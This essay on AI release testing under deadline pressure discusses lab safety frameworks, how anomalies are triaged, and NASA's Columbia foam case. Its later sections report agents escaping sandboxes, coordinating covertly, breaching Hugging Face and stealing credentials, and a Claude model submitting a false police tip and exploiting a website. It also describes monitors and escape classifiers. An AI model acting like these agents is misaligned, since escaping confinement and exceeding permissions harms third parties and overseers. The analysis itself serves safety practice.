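Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations that the board had approved in advance. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests beforehand because its best tests changed too often, and because predefined tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early.

Anthropic had a similar experience with fixed intervals. Its old policy called for evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) still lists this on its policy page among the times it fell short, and explains that the delay let its teams get better results out of the model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out what a model can do). In the same review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations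 had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. This is direct evidence from a developer that tight schedules make tests worse, but it is also a case of a company relaxing a rule after missing its own deadline.

A plan can allow for Anthropic's objections if it sets the decision rule in advance and leaves the list of tests open. The team may add a test at any time, and a bad result from it counts. A good result from an added test doesn't cancel a failure in a planned one, unless someone with no stake in the launch date explains in writing why the planned test was wrong. The testers of the coding agent could then build a new task with a nearly full disk on day six, but a manager couldn't dismiss the failure on day 19 by averaging it with better results.

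The plan should also name the version of the framework that applies. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after February 2026, and three of those revisions changed or clarified a capability threshold. The company publishes each change with its reasons, but a reviewer checking a launch from that spring still needs to know which version the testers used. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a reviewer could check the coding agent's 20 days and its limit of 1 in 10,000 only if someone had written those numbers down.

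Reserved time is the weakest of the four points. OpenAI's framework encourages automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check them, but it doesn't set aside days for results that nobody understands. The closest thing to this is a rule that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait applies to internal research, not to sales, but its merit is that Anthropic chose the number of days before knowing which model it would delay.

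The frameworks are also written for much more serious harms than a missing file. OpenAI's 2025 document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its later framework for regulators uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from one incident. One deleted log falls far below both thresholds, so a company that wants a rule for it has to include one in its own test plan.

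### Twenty business days in the EU code

The safety commitments in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) seem to go further on testers' time. An appendix appears to give at least 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for evaluators. A company planning around that figure should check the appendix, because an indication, unlike a minimum, leaves room for a shorter period with good reasons.

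Either way, the figure isn't legally binding, because the code is voluntary. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. A company wouldn't automatically break the law by giving its testers four days, but the Commission's AI Office could ask why that was adequate, and a rival's upcoming launch would be a poor justification.

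According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must also have a safety framework in place before release, and the framework must specify what triggers an evaluation. A regulator can then compare the framework with what the company did. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its safety framework.

The 20 days planned for the coding agent would match the figure in the code, but may leave little to spare. If the testers also have to design and debug their tests in that time, and this takes five days, they have time for only 30,000 runs. That is just enough for the limit of 1 in 10,000, provided the agent doesn't delete a single file.

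### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A plan written in advance can still contain an exception. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires against biological misuse of its own models if a rival releases a model that lacks comparable safeguards and could help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI reasons that the rival would already have raised the danger to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could no longer reduce it by as much.

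OpenAI attaches conditions to this. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause has some merit. If anyone can get dangerous help from another company's model, refusing similar requests may mostly inconvenience honest biologists. The public announcement would also stop OpenAI from loosening its rules quietly. A company with no such clause might break its framework under pressure, which would be worse for everyone who relies on the framework.

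The worry is a race to the bottom, because if every company promises only to stay a little safer than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. The last condition limits this, but outsiders would find it hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking and better coverage of misaligned models inside the company. It also complains that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same update as strengthening the requirements for reducing risk. Both could be right, since a requirement can become stricter and still lack a number. But without a number, OpenAI has a lot of room to judge for itself whether its safeguards are stronger than a rival's.

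The clause covers safeguards and doesn't permit anyone to shorten a test. If anything, it should add work, because confirming how well a rival's protections hold up takes time. But a manager might borrow the reasoning and forget the conditions. In the week a competitor launches a similar coding agent, the manager could easily argue that customers can already buy an agent that deletes things, so one more unexplained deletion hardly matters.

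### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic once promised more than OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which removed this unilateral commitment. The company said the new version built on two years' experience of what the policy did well and badly.

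Anthropic argues mainly that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

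The argument is strongest against a long halt to all development. Anthropic would not lose its place in safety research by delaying one product for two weeks, so the argument is a weak reason to launch with a question unanswered when two weeks of work would settle it.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones about "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could do the work of all its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their standard. It does not commit to delaying when competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably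 the most common situation. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

It did add a check on its use of the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve it too. The published analysis must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision.

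The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule. He still considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and argues that it makes later trust and coordination harder, between companies and with governments. The damage could extend well beyond Anthropic, since GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. It could also make companies less willing to slow down together, because each will do so only if it believes its rivals will too, and a withdrawn promise makes that harder to believe.

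Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused anyway. It stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, moving technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Scripps News reports that the company described the six weeks as a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, and they rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always react badly to a delay.

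The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it can stop without having promised to. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely, though he thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. But a test team can't use a decision like this in an argument with a manager. Under the old policy, a tester who thought the protections inadequate could point to a rule. The November pause was a choice by the company's leaders, who can reverse it. Amodei's proposed remedy is a law requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing. Such a law would also bind competitors, which would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

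### Reporting risk on a calendar

Anthropic's February rewrite also separated some of its risk reporting from its launches. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. System cards still come out with new models. But if the people writing a risk report need another week to understand an odd result, they can take it without delaying a product, so sales staff have no reason to hurry them.

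Regular reports also bring old decisions up for review. Anthropic must record where its precautions have changed since the last report, and reconsider decisions to use certain models internally in light of what it has since learned. But at a launch, everyone's attention is on the new model, and a question left open may never come up again unless someone must return to it on a set date.

The weakness is that a model can go on sale between reports. Anthropic covers this partly by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. Other models can be left until the next regular report. A report may describe the position as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so one published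 on 1 July may cover nothing after 1 June. A model launched on 2 June might then not appear in a report until the following January, unless the company decided that it was a big enough advance to need a separate analysis.

That decision is open to pressure as well. An odd new behaviour doesn't make a model more capable, so a model like the coding agent could delete logs for months without triggering a separate analysis. To close this gap, a company could add a trigger for unexplained behaviour alongside the one for capability.

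A reporting date is still a deadline. Anthropic found that its old three-month interval pushed teams to run evaluations often when they should have been running them more thoroughly. In July 2026 it introduced the 30-day allowance, partly so that authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. The pressure is milder than before a launch, because publishing a report three days late causes the company some embarrassment but loses it very little revenue.

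## Recording an anomaly and judging how serious it is

The plan for the coding agent gives testers ten working days to investigate any anomaly they judge serious. Somebody has to make that judgement soon after the discovery, usually knowing very little. In this step, which testers call triage, they decide how serious the anomaly is, who is responsible for it and whether work stops. If they decide on day five that the deleted log isn't serious, the ten-day investigation never starts, even though nobody has overruled the plan.

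Triage needs a written entry, because people remember an odd result differently once they have a theory about it. The tester saves the evidence, describes what happened, names an owner, assigns a severity, decides whether testing continues and sets the condition for closing the entry. For the deleted log, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Full transcript, copy of the disk, checkpoint and settings, all saved on day five |
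| What happened | While fixing a date error, the agent deleted a log that the task did not mention. The scoring script passed the run. |
| Owner | One named tester, with a named deputy |
| Severity | Serious for now: cause unknown, concealment possible |
| Testing | Continues, but each machine now keeps a hidden copy of any file the agent deletes |
| Closes when | The team can make the deletion happen at will and show what triggers it |

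### Saving the evidence before explaining it

An agent's run produces far more information than its score. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep, by default, all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. These include the instructions, any material the agent fetched, its written reasoning, and its actions and their results, all with timestamps. Recreating the event also requires the exact version of the model and its settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run.

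They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the coding agent, this means copying the disk. A transcript will show the command that deleted the log, but may not show that the disk was 98% full at the time. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but only as a clue, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what caused its action.

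Testing systems often wipe a machine after each run so the next one starts clean. Nobody wants to interrupt this when time is short, so the disk may be erased before anyone has read the transcript. When that happens, the anomaly record describes a run that nobody can recreate, or leaves out which checkpoint was tested.

The description should record what happened without picking an explanation. "The agent cleaned up a temporary file" and "the agent deleted a log that the task did not mention" can describe the same event, but a tester who writes the first has already accepted an innocent explanation. A colleague who later searches the entries for deletions won't find that one. Hurried testers write this way because explaining an oddity lets them close it without more work. A reviewer can look for entries that give a cause but no observations, and for edits that replace "deleted" with "cleaned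 up" as the launch gets closer.

### An owner and a severity

Each recorded anomaly should have one owner, who has time to investigate it and no responsibility for the launch date. Busy teams tend to assign it to a group or a shared inbox instead, and it then gets reassigned several times with very little work done.

To assign a severity, the team has to estimate the anomaly's effect after launch. One deletion in 10,000 runs suggests 100 a day if customers run a million tasks a day, but a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. If the agent averages λ deletions per 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing at most one is e^−λ × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 4.74 deletions per 10,000 runs, or roughly 470 a day. The corresponding lower limit is about five a day.

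These figures assume that the testers would have noticed a deletion in any of the 10,000 runs. If the scoring script ignores deletions, and the testers found this one after reading only 1,000 transcripts by hand, they should divide by 1,000 instead. The estimate then rises to 1,000 a day and the upper limit to about 4,700. So the entry should state how many runs somebody checked.

The team also has to judge how bad each deletion could be. It makes more sense to grade by the worst explanation that the evidence still allows, which is the principle behind OpenAI's sandbagging rule, than by actual damage. Sandboxes exist to prevent damage, so almost every anomaly in one will look trivial if testers grade by the damage it did. The missing log, for example, harmed nobody in the test.

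Under a deadline, severity grades tend to cluster just below the level that would delay the launch. Any one grade may be an honest judgment, but a reviewer should be suspicious of thirty entries just below that level and none at or above it, or of a grade that somebody lowered without adding evidence.

### How NASA reclassified a foam loss

NASA's space shuttle programme shows how much can depend on the grade an anomaly is given. Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, although the design requirements prohibited this. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced how NASA had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

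Once NASA listed a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific part of the agency had to resolve it before the next launch, or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, from a ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. The piece gouged the foam on a ring attached to one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended listing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier loss it had noticed from that ramp. Managers instead assigned the tank's project office an "action" to find the root cause and propose a fix.

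An action had a due date, but a launch could go ahead before the action was complete. The office's report was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. That deadline then slipped until after the planned return of the following flight, Columbia's. If the November flight had slipped beyond early December, the crew on the International Space Station would have passed their 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed its target date for launching the station's next section. The investigators concluded that this schedule appeared to have influenced the decision.

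The label also affected what people discussed. Programme rules did not require Columbia's readiness review to cover an open action, and the review documents don't mention the October foam loss. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Foam from the same place struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

The case for flying was weak even given what NASA knew in October. A briefing wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, using a count of 61 flights that left out three known losses. The count also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left one had ever been seen to do so. The investigators found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Dividing by all 113 flights would have given 6%, because every flight without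 a usable picture would have counted as a flight without a loss. Testers make the same mistake when they calculate a rate by dividing by all their transcripts, including those nobody has read.

Warnings can easily look obvious after a disaster, and managers who expected foam to do no serious harm had been right on more than 100 flights. But the errors in the briefing could have been found at the time, and the rule the managers set aside was NASA's own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticised the habit of relying on past success instead of testing to find out why systems did not meet their requirements.

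### Learning the wrong thing from a lucky escape

Some of that past success was luck. In December 1988, debris knocked a heat-resistant tile off Atlantis at a spot that happened to have a thick aluminium plate beneath it. The commander later told the investigators that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people judge near-misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They suspected that organisations count such events as successes and so feel safer. In their first study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. The participants gave similar ratings after a success and a near-miss, but significantly different ones after a failure.

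A second set of studies tested what people do next. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover, choosing its operations each day after being given estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near-misses. Students' payoffs depended on how the mission went, which gave them a reason to take the decision seriously. People who had read about near-misses chose the riskier option more often because the risk felt lower to them.

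A lucky outcome can be evidence of safety, but it is usually weak evidence. Suppose the testers think that a deletion destroys something a customer needs either half the time or one time in 20, and they consider the two rates equally likely. The next deletion then has a 27.5% chance of doing harm. If they learn that the missing log had a backup, so its deletion did no harm, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 66%. The chance of harm next time falls to about 21%. The testers can feel slightly safer, but they would be much too confident if they wrote "no impact" and closed the entry.

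The wording of the entry may help people judge how serious an anomaly is. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes when near-misses lead to complacency and when to action, using cases such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the 2012 paper's finding that people take more risks when they interpret near-misses as disasters that did not occur. So "deleted the only copy on this machine; a backup on another server survived" is a better entry than "log restored from backup".

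None of these experiments took place in an AI company, so we can't use them to estimate how often release testers make this mistake. Some evidence from real projects suggests that managers can reduce it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency recognised near-misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance.

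### Two default rules

Until someone knows what an anomaly means, a default rule has to settle whether work continues. A stop-first rule halts work until someone shows that the alarm is false, while a continue-first rule lets work go on unless someone shows danger. At NASA, the label "In-Flight Anomaly" triggered a stop-first rule and the label "action" a continue-first one. When the managers chose "action" instead, they moved the burden of proof from the people who wanted to continue to the people who were worried.

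The loss from stopping is the same whether or not the alarm is real. Let C be that loss, L the loss from ignoring a real alarm, and p the chance that the alarm is real. The average loss from continuing is pL, so stopping is better when pL is greater than C. Suppose the coding agent's testers raise 20 alarms, each stop takes half a day, and one alarm in 20 is real. The stops take ten days in all, so they are worthwhile only if catching the real problem avoids a loss greater than ten days of delay.

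They would also take up half the test period and leave time for only 20,000 runs, but the plan needs at least 30,000 even if no run includes a deletion. A company that stops for every anomaly would therefore have to delay the launch to finish its ordinary tests.

People also learn to ignore alarms when most of them are false. If 19 alarms in 20 are false, a tester who dismisses every one unread will be right 95% of the time and will get a lot more done. Colleagues who lose half a day to each alarm will probably encourage this. The habit shows up in the record as a drop in entries before launch while the number of runs stays the same, or as new entries that testers mark as duplicates within minutes.

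The problem gets worse with scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed the discovery of the fourth break-in by a Claude model. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found nothing else as severe. The first scan was deliberately broad, producing 2.3 million flags for each incident, and no company could stop work for each flag. An AI reviewer makes such a search possible, but people then have to check how often it misses something.

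Continue-first is convenient, and there is also a good argument for it, since more runs are often the quickest way to understand an anomaly. Its weakness is that the tester who raised the alarm now has to prove danger, perhaps with no spare machines and four days left. A manager under pressure will notice the money a stop costs the company this week much more easily than the harm from continuing, which comes after the launch and falls mostly on customers. Where this rule has failed, entries in the record were still open on launch day, and their due dates had moved more than once.

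For the coding agent, a sensible compromise is to stop the test immediately if the behaviour could affect anything outside the test machine, and otherwise to continue while saving more evidence. A stop can also be limited to one task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automatic detector, that flags models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a person, while other tasks can carry on. Stopping this way causes little disruption, but it works only for kinds of behaviour that someone has thought of in advance, so the classifier would not be expected to react to a deleted log.

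### Anthropic's false tip to the police

Anthropic applied a stop-first rule on 23 July 2026. It began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests that day, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all such tests without waiting to confirm this. When it widened its search to other kinds of test, it found less dramatic cases, which it disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

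Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes cases that fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. In one test, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site's code and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", and many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

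The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police centre that checks tips.

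AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

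Most of that delay passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was an anomaly to triage, so a better procedure for recording anomalies would have saved nine days at most. To shorten the other 72 days, a person or program would have had to check the transcripts sooner. Still, nine days is a long time to leave a false tip in police records, and Anthropic could have warned the police before it knew the cause.

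Late discovery also increases the risk that the evidence will have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for suspected misuse. If a company applied the same 30-day limit to its test transcripts, one from 18 July would be deleted on 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found this one. Companies need to keep test records for at least as long as the slowest discovery is likely to take.

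Anthropic found that its cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The police agreed that the impact was limited, but said that their own safeguards had limited it and that this did not make the model's behaviour less serious. For triage, the police's view is stronger, because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control had caught the tip. Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That reading matters more for finding the cause, and the company says it may change with further analysis.

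Anthropic's response was stricter than its severity rating might suggest. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whereas an earlier cutoff had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. Developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet, so Anthropic dropped some of these tests and ran others offline, losing some of its usual ways of comparing models.

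### Closing the entry

Anthropic will restore access once it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to AFP. One strength of this closing condition is that it depends on a result rather than a date. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a similar condition, under which teams that the company had moved to other work had to meet set security criteria before they could go back.

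"Reliably" is still open to interpretation. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking measures stopped every case in its report, but its engineers already knew about those cases. A stronger condition would require the measures to catch new examples written by someone who hadn't seen how the measures work.

NASA's records of foam loss show how the conditions for closing an anomaly can weaken. In 1983 NASA closed its first anomaly about foam from the ramp after repairing the orbiter's tiles, and the paperwork for the next flight did not mention fixing the cause of the foam loss. In 1990 engineers made small holes in the foam on the theory that trapped gas was causing the loss, but NASA was still studying that theory in 2003. In 1992 two NASA offices opened separate entries for the same foam loss. One closed its entry two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk",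 and the other decided that the foam was not a safety issue. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the threat to be understood and unlikely to recur, but the 1992 loss was the third of its kind that NASA had recorded.

In an AI company, the signs would be many entries closed just before a launch, a closing condition that someone rewrote after the investigation began, or a closing note about repairing the damage. Restoring the coding agent's log from a backup would not meet the closing condition in its entry, and neither would rerunning the task until the agent behaved. Instructing the agent never to delete logs might stop the deletions, but the testers still wouldn't know whether it had been hiding something.

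If they can't explain the deletion by day 15, the entry should stay open and go to whoever decides on the launch. By then the agent will have completed 30,000 runs. If it hasn't deleted another log, the estimate will have fallen to about 33 deletions a day, with an upper limit near 160, but the cause will be no clearer than it was on day five.

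## A worked case: the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In the preceding six and a half weeks, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving at least three times, and each time testing carried on or soon restarted. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The report covers what the agents did much more fully than what the staff were thinking, but its dates are enough to work out roughly who knew what at each point.

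Each agent was a copy of a model, working on its own task in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the open internet. In July the agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products while they took ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

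### 26 May: one team sees agents online

OpenAI began testing the research model on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, an agent in a training run tried to get online and failed. By mid-May, agents that were supposed to work separately had started leaving one another messages on a shared software service. On 26 May, some of them left the test environment and reached the internet.

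Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew about the access by late May. That's fair, but according to the technical report, the leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, still didn't know about the message board.

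OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported what it had seen or, if it did, what answer it got. So there may have been no decision to continue. Work continues by default if nobody records an anomaly or assigns someone to handle it.

The team could have asked to pause the affected runs while someone worked out how the agents had got online. Judging by the repairs in July, this might have delayed research by a few days, on models with no launch date. Letting the runs continue was riskier than it may have looked, because the models were still being trained. The research model trained during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that their attempts to probe systems outside their task became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the model.

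A wider search might have found other problems. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. Nothing published connects that agent to the ones the team saw in May, but a review that began in late May would have been under way when the agent accessed the portal.

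### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The responders had correctly identified the source of the alert, but they may not have known two important facts. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the evening before, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the responders discovered this before July. It also doesn't say whether they knew that another team had seen agents online a month earlier.

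Without those facts, the alert could easily have looked like normal activity from ExploitGym, which is meant to make agents attack practice targets. Nobody would stop the test over such attacks, but these agents had attacked OpenAI's own network.

The rule for comparing losses from the discussion of triage gives a rough idea of when stopping would have been worthwhile. Suppose a stop would have taken two days, about as long as the one in July. After the breach, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Counting only these delays, stopping was worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-seven chance of preventing the longer pause.

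The real threshold was probably lower. A company loses more from a day without training its next product than from a day without one test, and the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. It also leaves out the investigation, which experts thought had used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, so it might have paused for some of that time anyway. The on-call staff couldn't have known any of these figures in June.

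### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it went down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weakness blocked. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software, and on 7 July cybersecurity testing resumed.

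In some ways this was a good response. The responders stopped the tests, saved evidence and promptly told the software's maker. But the leaders didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though the responders had seen agents using it on 27 June. The rebuild also wiped the messages from the live service, so anyone looking at it on 7 July would have found nothing odd.

OpenAI seems to have restarted the tests because it had fixed the flaw it knew about, much as NASA closed its first entry on foam loss after repairing the tiles. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had found another way out and were back on the internet.

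The leaders could have kept testing paused until someone explained why agents with separate tasks had worked together to take over the service. That might have taken weeks, and a long pause would also have harmed safety, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A less disruptive option was to restart without the shared service, which OpenAI removed from this environment after the breach. Tasks that needed to install software would have failed or needed changes, but the others could have continued.

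### 11 to 20 July: a week before OpenAI recognises its own agents

Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. By the end of 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

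At that point, people in different parts of OpenAI knew that its agents had been online in May and had taken over an internal service in early July. Someone who knew both facts might have checked whether the agents had been contacting Hugging Face. Searching network records would probably have taken hours and could have saved up to three days.

The alert that exposed the agents, about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

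On 26 August OpenAI conceded that it had missed chances to act. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote "should have". The second wording is a clearer admission, because any signal could have led to a response, whereas "should" means that staff had enough information to act.

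### What executives told worried employees

On 29 September The New York Times published an article about earlier warnings, and DT Next reprinted it in full. Months before the breach, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI then introduced no additional security measures.

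The reporters saw messages between the employees and the executives, so the account rests on more than what people remembered after a scandal. But the article doesn't name the employees, give the dates of the emails or identify the models discussed in them.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The article quotes no denial of the exchange.

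Staff may also have become more reluctant to raise concerns since then. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, including two who had worked on its investigation of the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident. They disputed OpenAI's account in a public letter and wrote that the abrupt dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But if current staff believe the letter, they may be slower to report something odd.

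### How far the schedule explains the failure

The release schedule best explains why nobody was watching the agents closely. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, but had not used them on the ExploitGym runs. The two employees had worried about a similar problem. If executives turned down better monitoring to protect a launch date, the deadline helped cause the breach well before anyone had to decide whether to stop a test.

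There is much less evidence that the schedule affected the decisions on 27 June and 7 July. The research model had no launch date, and nothing published suggests that the on-call staff were thinking about one. Still, a deadline for one model can affect tests of another if they share staff and machines. GPT-5.6 Sol was going through the same tests, and one of the models that misbehaved on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next big release. Staff who are used to keeping product tests moving may well do the same with research tests.

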